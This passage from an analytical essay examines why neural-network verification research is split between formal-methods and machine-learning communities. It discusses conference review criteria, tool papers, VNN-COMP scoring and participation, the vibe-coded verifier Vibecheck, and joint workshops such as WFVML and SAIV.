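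Outsiders cannot obtain every tool's source code. PyRAT, for example, is closed source, so they can test its answers but cannot inspect how it reached them. The public files are on GitHub, which would not qualify for an Available badge at CAV or TACAS. The competition evaluates only verifiers. If the imagined team entered its verifier, the organisers would independently count the instances it solved, and a rival's counterexample could expose a false proof, but nobody would retrain the team's classifier or check its claim of 66%.

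## What publication rewards, and what that explains

One common explanation for the split blames the way researchers earn publications:

1. Machine-learning conferences reward a higher number on a standard dataset.
2. Formal-methods conferences reward a correctness argument, a working tool or a new class of property.
3. Researchers choose projects that they expect to publish.
4. The two literatures therefore drift apart, even when they concern the same property.

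Researchers who complain about the split do not claim that reviewers' preferences caused it, so that claim needs evidence of its own. The WFVML organisers blamed the two fields' different audiences and conferences. In *Formal Methods for Machine Learning*, Urban proposed making formal methods "more appealing to the ML community", which suggests that she saw a lack of demand. Cordeiro and colleagues depict training methods and verification methods as two parallel pipelines, and only the verification pipeline has a formal language for stating properties.

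### The written criteria

Reviewer guidelines give little support to the first premise. ICLR tells its reviewers that a valuable paper "does not necessarily require state-of-the-art results". NeurIPS has authors choose one of five contribution types and adjusts its criteria to each. In formal methods, the ACM's programming languages group, SIGPLAN (2025), circulated the call for CAV 2026. FMCAD's *Call for Papers* for 2026 describes two categories.

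| Venue and type of paper | What the rules emphasise |
|---|---|
| CAV, regular | Correctness, technical depth, significance, novelty and clarity |
| FMCAD, regular | New foundations, theory or better algorithms, with experiments where applicable |
| FMCAD, tool and case study | The design, implementation or use of verification technology in a practical setting |
| NeurIPS, general | Sound claims and new insight, which can come from evaluating existing methods |
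| NeurIPS, theory | Correct proofs, with no need for experiments |
| NeurIPS, use-inspired | A real need outside the NeurIPS community, often with unusual datasets |
| NeurIPS, negative results | A surprising failure, explained by deeper analysis |

Formal methods and machine learning both value correctness, so it does not distinguish their stated review criteria. NeurIPS asks reviewers whether a submission handles a difficult task better than earlier work, and a higher certified accuracy is an easy way to show that it does. But that is one question among many, and reviewers may not weigh the questions as the guidelines intend.

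### Papers about tools

The clearest documented difference is the tool paper, a category for articles whose main contribution is software. CAV describes its scope as having "an emphasis on practical verification tools" and accepts full and short tool papers. None of the five NeurIPS paper types is specifically for software.

Researchers can earn credit in a tool paper for work that would add little to a theory paper. RWTH Aachen University's *Tool Paper at CAV 2026* describes a tool paper about Caesar, a verifier for programs that make random choices. Caesar's developers presented the underlying languages at the conference OOPSLA in 2023. The CAV paper covers five years of development, including an extension for a popular code editor and better handling of logical quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists").

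New versions of a tool can also lead to new papers. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes additions to the verifier NNV. Most extend it to new kinds of input, network or property, and these extensions would not raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. One verifies a network whose weights, rather than inputs, may vary within limits. Others handle video, three-dimensional scans and networks that operate on graphs. FairNNV certifies fairness properties, such as that a decision stays the same when only a protected attribute changes.

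The tool category is therefore documented. Formal-methods reviewers also seem to favour a new class of property, but this is an inference from papers like this one, since the calls for papers do not list it.

### What researchers submit

Some habits in machine learning suggest that authors expect reviewers to care about the headline number. Papers on certified training used to report only the best of three random seeds, and several smoothing papers claimed record results based on average certified radius. These habits fit the incentive argument, but they are not direct evidence of what reviewers demanded. Researchers would also be tempted to copy older results instead of rerunning the experiments even if reviewers did not care about rankings, because copying saves weeks of computation.

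A better test would compare accepted and rejected papers of similar quality, some with a record result and some without. Researchers could try this with ICLR submissions, which are public during review. Accepted papers alone can only show that a record is not always necessary. For example, ICML published the critique of certificates by Cullen and colleagues and the study of Pareto fronts by Kaulen and colleagues, which compared existing training methods.

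The publications of NeuralSAT's developers are a small test of whether authors adapt to venues. Ladner and colleagues list eleven of the group's papers. The group sent its tool paper to CAV and a short competition paper to SAIV, a symposium on AI verification. Its NeurIPS papers cover verification by parts, the use of reinforcement learning, and proofs that a separate program can check. The tool paper's venue fits the incentive argument, but NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, accepted the work on checkable proofs, which is about as purely concerned with correctness as any work in this field.

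All eleven titles are about verification, whatever the venue. The group seems to choose a venue for each paper while keeping the same main subject. This is a single, successful group, so we can infer little from its record about researchers whose work reviewers rejected.

### Training, users and hardness

That pattern fits a simpler explanation, that researchers keep using the methods they learned. NeuralSAT's developers adapted a technique they knew from formal methods, a logic solver's way of learning from failed cases. Kolter, whose background was in machine learning, changed the network's loss function. On this view, the communities would differ even if their conferences had identical rules. But background does not explain everything. The Munich team behind CORA, a tool from control systems research, also trains robust networks, using the same geometric sets it uses for verification.

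Another explanation looks to the people who will use the results. Collins Aerospace contributed a competition benchmark of networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last, using sensor readings from recent flights. According to its description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, aviation authorities have to approve such products, and the company wanted closer contact between verification researchers and its industry. The properties reflect this:

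- When between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40%, the estimate stays within limits.
- When inputs shift in a given direction by 5% to 20%, the estimate moves in the expected direction.
- When the inputs lie in stated ranges, so does the estimate.

An authority that must approve this network needs a verdict on each rule. The builder of an image classifier can retrain it and may care more about how many images receive a guarantee. These needs explain some of the difference in what researchers prove and report, but they cannot explain all of it, because at least ten of the 24 benchmarks in the competition's regular track concern image recognition, and most of those come from researchers with no regulator in mind.

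The difficulty of verification also leads researchers to different approaches. The CORA team notes that verifying a single instance can take several days. Whatever publication rewarded, researchers could therefore leave the small ACAS Xu networks as they were but had good reason to retrain CIFAR-10 classifiers.

Publication incentives are a more plausible cause of reporting habits than computational hardness, which gives researchers no reason to publish only their best seed or to add proofs and counterexamples together in one score. For the choice between verifying a network and retraining it, hardness is the explanation that needs fewer assumptions, because a researcher who never published would face the same choice.

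### The competition as an incentive

The first two premises also draw too sharp a contrast, because the formal-methods community has its own leaderboard in VNN-COMP, which takes place alongside CAV. A good rank has value outside the competition. The University of Illinois' *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* reported α,β-CROWN's fourth consecutive win in 2024, with first place on all 21 benchmarks. George Mason University's *George Mason’s ROARS lab retains its ranking as a leader* (2025) announced second place for NeuralSAT in the same year, although the organisers' report ranks the tool eighth.

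Individual researchers also list their ranks. Haoze Wu's *CV* lists second place overall in 2023 under awards and honours, and names Marabou as a system under development. Marabou's results that year included the perfect score on vision transformers, which was later found to be unsound. Researchers get credit for a rank immediately, but errors may be found a year or more later.

The scoring favours tools engineered to handle many kinds of network. Because all benchmarks have equal weight, a tool that cannot read one benchmark's networks loses up to 100 points. Bright entered 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks and averaged 91 points on them. PyRAT averaged 76 across all 24 and finished four places higher.

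Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, so it probably skipped harder benchmarks and its average overstates its performance. Even so, the scoring clearly rewards supporting more benchmarks. If Bright had matched the best tool on all 11 benchmarks, it would have gained 99.5 points and moved up one place. Supporting two more benchmarks and scoring 75 on each would have gained it 150 points and moved it up two. Rewarding broader support is reasonable because users also benefit when a verifier can read more networks, but it is different from rewarding a better algorithm.

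Teams may also choose settings for each benchmark. The NNV team says it tailors its approach to each one, while the NeuralSAT team says its tool needs no tuning. NeuralSAT finished one place higher, so a tool can do well without tuning. The organisers nevertheless list less tuning among their aims for future years, along with benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

Teams or individuals who competed in 2026 had also proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. Six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 report belonged to a competing team, including Bak, whom VNN-COMP lists as one of two general chairs. This potential conflict of interest could do only limited damage, because the organisers score results automatically and publish them, and nobody on the winning team co-wrote the report. Bak's group proposed three of the regular benchmarks, yet its older tool nnenum came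 11th.

### Competition papers

University departments often count publications, and a high rank in VNN-COMP is not one. Since 2025, however, entrants have been able to publish a competition contribution paper of four to six pages, which is peer reviewed and appears in the SAIV proceedings. According to VNN-COMP's call for participation, the organisers wanted to encourage people to enter and took the idea from SV-COMP, a competition for software verifiers. The organisers evidently accept the argument's third premise, that researchers respond to publication incentives.

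VNN-COMP accepts these papers only for tools and benchmarks that take part, and its organisers state that they are not full research papers, which limits the credit they carry. The NeuralSAT and CORA teams have each published one, as has Sarthak Das for SobolBox, whose UNSAT answers are unsound by design. Such a paper therefore shows that someone entered and explained a tool, but it is not evidence that the tool's proofs are correct.

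The scheme also rewards people who write specifications, because they can publish a paper about a benchmark they propose. This may matter more for the split than the papers on tools. An aerospace engineer or a researcher in certified training can contribute a problem and get a citation for it without building a verifier.

### Vibecheck

The academic value of building a tool depends partly on how hard it is to build. Vibecheck, the two-month project by Wehbe and Bak, is a test case. It came second in 2026 with 97% of the winner's score. Wehbe and Bak built it with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's model Opus 4.8, and call it "vibe-coded", meaning that a language model wrote the software from a person's instructions in ordinary language. Bak described the process in a July 2026 blog post, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*.

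α,β-CROWN's developers began work in 2020, but two months against six years is a misleading comparison. By the team's own description, Vibecheck combines known techniques, including bound propagation, a mixed-integer solver and slopes optimised in the style of α-CROWN. The only part that the team suggests could be new is its GPU-based branch and bound, which it calls "maybe new". Other researchers had spent years finding out which techniques work, and the competition supplied public benchmarks on which to test them. Bak also had long experience, having published nnenum's methods in 2020 and 2021.

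Vibecheck shows that two experts with a coding agent can now turn published methods into a leading verifier within a few months. Its lead over nnenum, which the same group entered, doesn't measure the agent's contribution, because nnenum ran without a GPU and attempted about half as many benchmarks.

If many groups can build working tools quickly, a tool becomes weaker evidence of a research contribution. An editor extension or support for another type of layer would no longer suggest years of work. Conferences could give more credit for new algorithms, specifications or long-term maintenance. Otherwise, whoever implements a method fastest could get much of the credit for it, while its inventors get a citation.

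There is still a good case for keeping the tool paper. Writing a verifier in two months does not make it less useful to an engineer, and quick development helps people without a large team. Three of the 2026 tools, Agate, SobolBox and SuperSimple, were one-person entries. More verifiers would also allow more cross-checking, provided they do not share a library or copy the same mistake from published code.

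Checking soundness is more urgent now that a model can write a large verifier faster than a person can read it. A competition record without penalties, such as Vibecheck's, does not prove that a verifier is sound. But checking code is also becoming less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. The project did not verify a neural-network verifier, which would need a different and probably harder specification. If the method carries over, CAV could reasonably expect a tool paper to include a machine-checked proof of the tool's core, or at least a checker for its answers.

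Machine-learning papers would change less. A coding agent can reimplement an older training method in an afternoon, which removes one excuse for copying its published result. But a fair comparison of training methods takes thousands of GPU hours, which the agent can't supply, so researchers would still have much the same reason to avoid one.

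## Workshops, symposia and a competition meant to join the two

Researchers in either community can build a career without attending the other's conferences, so since 2017 several groups have organised meetings for both. Their calls usually promise to bring people together, which is an easy promise to keep. Joining the communities would take more than that:

- People from both communities speak, present papers or sit on the programme committee.
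- Authors report results by both standards, giving certified accuracy over a test set as well as solved instances, and state what their soundness claim covers.
- Both communities can use the same file formats for networks and properties.
- Methods and benchmarks from one community's venues turn up in the other's tools and papers.

Shared attendance is the easiest form of contact to arrange and the weakest evidence that the two fields have joined, because researchers can attend the same event and go on working as before. Programmes also don't show who attended, since they list speakers and authors but not the audience.

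| Meeting | Dates | Host conference |
|---|---|---|
| Dagstuhl seminar 17351, Machine Learning and Formal Methods | 27 August to 1 September 2017 | None |
| FoMLAS, Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems | Yearly, 2018 to 2023 | CAV |
| VNN, Verification of Neural Networks | 25–27 March 2019 and 21 July 2020 | AAAI, then CAV |
| WOLVERINE, Workshop on Open Problems in Learning and Verification of Neural Networks | 2021 to 2023 | FLoC in 2022 |
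| WFVML, Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning | 2022 and 2023 | ICML |
| SAIV, Symposium on AI Verification | Yearly since 2024 | CAV |

The Federated Logic Conference (FLoC) occasionally brings together logic conferences, including CAV. Only WFVML met at one of the three main machine-learning conferences.

### Four early attempts

Susmit Jha, Andreas Krause, Sanjit Seshia and Xiaojin Zhu organised a 2017 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German research centre that hosts small seminars for computer scientists. In *Machine Learning and Formal Methods*, they describe the two fields as communities that had "rarely intersected". About 40 people came. The organisers arranged tutorials to establish a common vocabulary and tried to combine speakers from both fields in each session. They also assigned seats at random for each meal, with about equal numbers from each community at every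 table. One participant later told them that the seminar had led directly to a new research project.

Neural networks took up only part of the week. The nine session topics included adversarial analysis and repair, and deep learning and verification, but also theorem proving and probabilistic programming. The participants also joined a neighbouring seminar for a panel on floating-point problems in machine-learning programs. Three years later, Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to fool a verifier.

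Some participants planned joint workshops at the main conferences of both fields, including CAV and ICML. Those who stayed involved came mostly from formal methods. Jha, Martin Vechev and Armando Solar-Lezama joined the FoMLAS committee for 2019. Krause and Zhu, the organisers from machine learning, are not among those named for FoMLAS 2019, the 2019 VNN symposium or SAIV 2024.

FoMLAS had a narrower purpose. In *CFP*, Katz (2019) asked how formal methods could make autonomous systems with machine-learned parts more predictable, explainable and accountable. One example was whether anyone can be sure that a self-driving car will never accelerate towards a pedestrian. He chaired the workshop with Nina Narodytska of VMware Research. *Editor's Preface* (Amir, Isac and colleagues, 2023) reports that the sixth and last edition ran for two days in Paris and included 14 papers. Its tutorial on the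 specification language Vehicle and its two invited talks, on compositional verification and VNN-COMP, all covered topics from the formal-methods side.

The organisers of the AAAI symposium at Stanford were more ambitious. They wanted to bridge the divides between fields and collect shared benchmarks. They accepted papers already appearing elsewhere, so nobody had to give up a conference publication to take part. But seven of the eight people named in their call were also chairs or committee members of FoMLAS that July.

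Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University and Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University organised the next VNN meeting, which moved to CAV and took place online. In VNN20 (2020), they repeated the complaint that researchers published their results in separate communities, but left out the sentence about bridging the divides.

WOLVERINE gave more time to discussion. Its *Workshop on Open Problems in Learning and Verification of Neural Networks* describes the challenge as making the two fields "speak a common language". The 2022 edition in Haifa lasted four hours, according to WOLVERINE, with an hour each for a keynote, short talks, round tables and posters. The three round tables, each hosted by a speaker, covered safe reinforcement learning, explainable AI and the robustness of neural networks. Participants had to register through FLoC, so machine-learning researchers had to travel to a logic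 conference to take part.

### WFVML and its unsuccessful NeurIPS proposal

WFVML instead brought formal verification to a machine learning conference. Fraunhofer's *Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning 2022* dates the first edition to 22 July 2022 in Baltimore, where ICML met that year. The ICML programme lists six invited talks and 23 papers, and it is the best evidence for any of these meetings that researchers from both fields attended.

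The workshop included papers from both fields. From formal methods, Stanley Bak and Dung Tran showed that a compressed early version of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, was unsafe. Taylor Johnson, Alessio Lomuscio and Clark Barrett co-wrote other papers. From machine learning, Zico Kolter co-wrote a paper on classifiers that can flag adversarial inputs, De Palma and colleagues presented a method of certified training, and Voráček and Hein presented their correction for rounding errors in randomized smoothing.

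ICML's *2nd Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning* (2023) lists eight invited speakers and a team of ten from several institutions. Its organisers wanted to raise awareness of formal verification, which implies that they did not expect ICML's audience to know much about it. Rudy Bunel and M. Pawan Kumar of Google DeepMind are among the authors listed in ICML's *Afternoon Poster Session*. No industrial AI laboratory appears among the organisations behind the 13 tools in the 2026 competition.

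The WFVML organisers proposed a full-day workshop at NeurIPS 2024 in Vancouver. They changed "of" in the name to "and", making it the Workshop on Formal Verification and Machine Learning, because they also wanted to cover using machine learning to help verify ordinary software. WFVML is not among the 56 workshops in the NeurIPS programme, which does not show whether NeurIPS rejected the proposal or the organisers withdrew it.

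NeurIPS did host a workshop on adversarial robustness that year, the third edition of AdvML-Frontiers, which focused on large models that process both text and images. Such models are far larger than the networks that complete verifiers can handle, so part of the interest in robustness may have moved to systems too large to certify.

ICLR has since hosted VerifAI, a workshop subtitled "AI Verification in the Wild", in 2025 and again on 26 April 2026. It centres on code and proofs that AI systems generate, so it is not the successor to WFVML that its name suggests. A proof assistant can check such a proof without any knowledge of the network that produced it, whereas certified robustness is a claim about the network itself.

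Other new meetings have taken up similar subjects. VERIFAI, a separate 2026 workshop with nearly the same name, focuses on making vibe coding efficient and reliable. AIPV met in Tokyo in May 2026, alongside the formal-methods conference FM, to discuss theorem proving and verification as a setting for AI reasoning. These meetings may bring formal methods and machine learning closer together but do little for robustness certificates.

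### How two workshops became SAIV

In 2024, FoMLAS and WOLVERINE merged into SAIV, which met alongside CAV in Montreal. Seven people chaired the first edition, including Katz and Narodytska from FoMLAS and Johnson from VNN. In the call for papers, they promised only informal proceedings, and a formal volume if enough people were interested. Springer did publish one, so a SAIV paper now counts as a publication, unlike a talk at a discussion workshop.

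The merger left the symposium with two numbering systems. In their calls, the organisers continue the count from FoMLAS, which had held six editions by 2023, so they called the 2024 meeting the seventh. The numbering of the proceedings includes only meetings named SAIV, so Avni, Giacobbe and colleagues (2024), in *Preface*, introduced the volume for the first symposium. Giacobbe and Lukina (2026), in *Preface*, describe the 2025 meeting as the eighth in a volume titled "Second International Symposium".

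The 2026 meeting took place in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July. SAIV's *2nd CfP* (2026) calls it the ninth meeting, and the publisher's description of its proceedings, *AI Verification*, calls it the third. The count of nine equals six editions of FoMLAS plus three of SAIV.

SAIV is small but growing. In 2025 it received 28 submissions and published 13 of them, along with four papers about VNN-COMP. In 2026 it received 34 submissions and published 17 full papers and four competition papers. The publisher's wording suggests that the 34 include the competition papers, which would put the acceptance rate at 62%. If the competition papers were counted separately, as in 2025, the rate was 50%.

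Some of the growth may come from a new FLoC track, which was open only to papers based on submissions to CAV, IJCAR (automated reasoning), KR (knowledge representation) or SAT (logic solvers). Its deadline was 1 May, five weeks after the one for ordinary papers. The track made SAIV more convenient for people already submitting to a logic conference. The chairs, Guy Avni and Christian Schilling, did not offer an equivalent for papers submitted to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.

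Machine-learning researchers can instead give a presentation-only talk about work that will not appear in the proceedings. Avni and Schilling justify this category by noting that papers from the two fields "are dispersed across many conferences". Researchers can still publish the paper elsewhere, but the talk does not give them an additional publication.

Even at SAIV, neural-network verification is only one of 11 topics in the 2026 call, which also covers program synthesis, automated theorem proving and control systems.

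### The competition as an institution

Johnson and Liu started VNN-COMP as part of VNN20. They invited participants in February 2020 and expected to model it on ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that verify control systems and other systems that combine continuous and discrete behaviour. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) lists the competition's goals as setting standards, comparing tools, shaping future research and bringing researchers together.

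The competition's first edition had eight teams and no winner. Each team used its own hardware, with between 4 and 40 processors, so nobody could compare the running times. In 2021 the organisers introduced common file formats and ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. When tools disagreed that year, a majority vote decided which answer was right. Since 2022 the rules have required a counterexample, which is closer to what formal methods researchers accept as evidence.

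Both sides contributed money and work to the competition. In 2022, the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich, which developed AI2, paid for the teams' test runs. Mark Müller, who co-developed the training method SABR at ETH, was first author of that year's competition report. The WFVML organisers later thanked him for helping with their NeurIPS proposal.

The number of teams has fluctuated. Twelve entered in 2021 and eleven in 2022. Eight submitted tools in 2025, though one withdrew, and eleven took part in 2026. Brix and colleagues noticed a widening gap between how many teams registered and how many submitted a tool. They suspected that supporting the standard formats and so many kinds of benchmark was too much work for some newcomers.

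Much of the recent growth came from people already involved. Six tools in the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues had not competed in 2025. Existing teams at Vanderbilt and Stony Brook built two of them, n2v and Vibecheck, and Kaulen, one of the organisers, built SuperSimple. David Shriver, who wrote Agate, had co-presented the competition at FoMLAS in 2023. The other two were ACT, from the University of New South Wales, and Bright, from the University of Kent. In 2025, members of the tool teams also reviewed the competition papers, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

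Formal-methods venues host the competition. VNN-COMP (2025) lists every edition up to 2024 as part of CAV, and the next two took place at SAIV, again alongside CAV. Yet α,β-CROWN, which came from machine learning, has won every year since 2021. Under the 2026 VNN-COMP call, teams do not have to attend the conference, so a machine-learning group can win without meeting anyone from CAV. A list of entrants is therefore weak evidence of contact between the two fields.

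The VNN-COMP organisers have also tried to recruit elsewhere. In January 2026 they ran a half-day session at the AAAI conference in Singapore, which they advertised to "the Broader AI Community". Half of it introduced neural-network verification, and the other half showed people how to propose a benchmark or enter a tool. AAAI covers all of AI, so the session brought the competition closer to machine-learning researchers, though AAAI is not one of their three main conferences.

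### Do machine-learning researchers come to SAIV?

SAIV's committee had 36 members in 2024, including Kaidi Xu, who helped to develop α,β-CROWN, Linyi Li, who co-wrote the survey *SoK*, and Ravi Mangal, who had defended norm-ball certificates. Two other members, Suman Jana and Gagandeep Singh, had been invited speakers at the first WFVML. Eight of the 14 people who had chaired FoMLAS or sat on its committee in 2019 were also members. None of the five researchers who wrote the two certified-defence papers of 2018 was on the committee.

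Invited speakers are a better test, because organisers can choose people who would not otherwise come. In 2025, two of the six were already insiders. Luca Arnaboldi had co-presented the Vehicle tutorial at FoMLAS, and Guillermo Perez had served on the 2024 committee.

SAIV chose a broader range of speakers for 2026. Sara Magliacane had co-organised a NeurIPS workshop on learning causal representations. Lenka Tětková spoke about interpreting, probing and steering the internal representations of neural networks. Solar-Lezama, who gave the keynote, had attended the 2017 Dagstuhl seminar and co-organised a NeurIPS workshop on mathematical reasoning in 2024. SAIV invited machine-learning researchers, but none of the five speakers is known mainly for certified training.

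The setting also favours formal-methods researchers. According to INESC-ID's *FLoC 2026* (2026), more than 2,100 people came to Lisbon for ten logic conferences and 86 workshops. A CAV author could attend SAIV on the same trip, whereas most machine-learning researchers would have had to travel specially for a two-day symposium. Urban repeated her complaint about the lack of dialogue in October 2024, at the SPLASH conference. By then FoMLAS had run for six years, and the first SAIV had taken place three months earlier.

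### Formats, standards and results

The competition has done the most to promote common formats. Since 2021, entrants from both communities have read networks in ONNX and properties in VNN-LIB. But these formats suit individual instances better than whole test sets, since measuring certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way would normally take 10,000 separate queries.

Methods have also crossed between venues. According to ICML's *Poster Session*, Zhouxing Shi, Huan Zhang, Kolter and others presented an extension of branch and bound at ICML's workshop in 2023 that later appeared at TACAS and became part of α,β-CROWN. A year earlier, Serge Durand and Augustin Lemesle had presented ReCIPH, a rule for deciding which input to split, which is now part of their tool PyRAT. In both cases the researchers carried their own work across, so the examples show that the venues were open to them, but not that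 other researchers adopted their ideas.

The competition offers better evidence of adoption. In 2020, every team used only CPUs. By 2022, the top three tools used GPUs and branch and bound. The top two, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, also used extra constraints to tighten their bounds, an approach that Brix and colleagues trace to ERAN, a 2021 entry from the ETH group. The public ranking gave every team a reason to study the leaders' methods, although published papers could have spread the idea without a competition.

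Benchmarks have also moved between the workshops and the competition. Haoyu He and colleagues presented NN4SysBench, a set of networks for tasks inside computer systems, at the first WFVML. The 2026 competition included 194 instances from the NN4Sys benchmark.

Papers that use both standards are the rarest. The clearest example is Kaulen's Challenging Certified Training benchmark, which has results of both kinds. The participating teams voted it into the regular track, but it supplied less than 2% of that track's instances, and Kaulen was already working in both communities.
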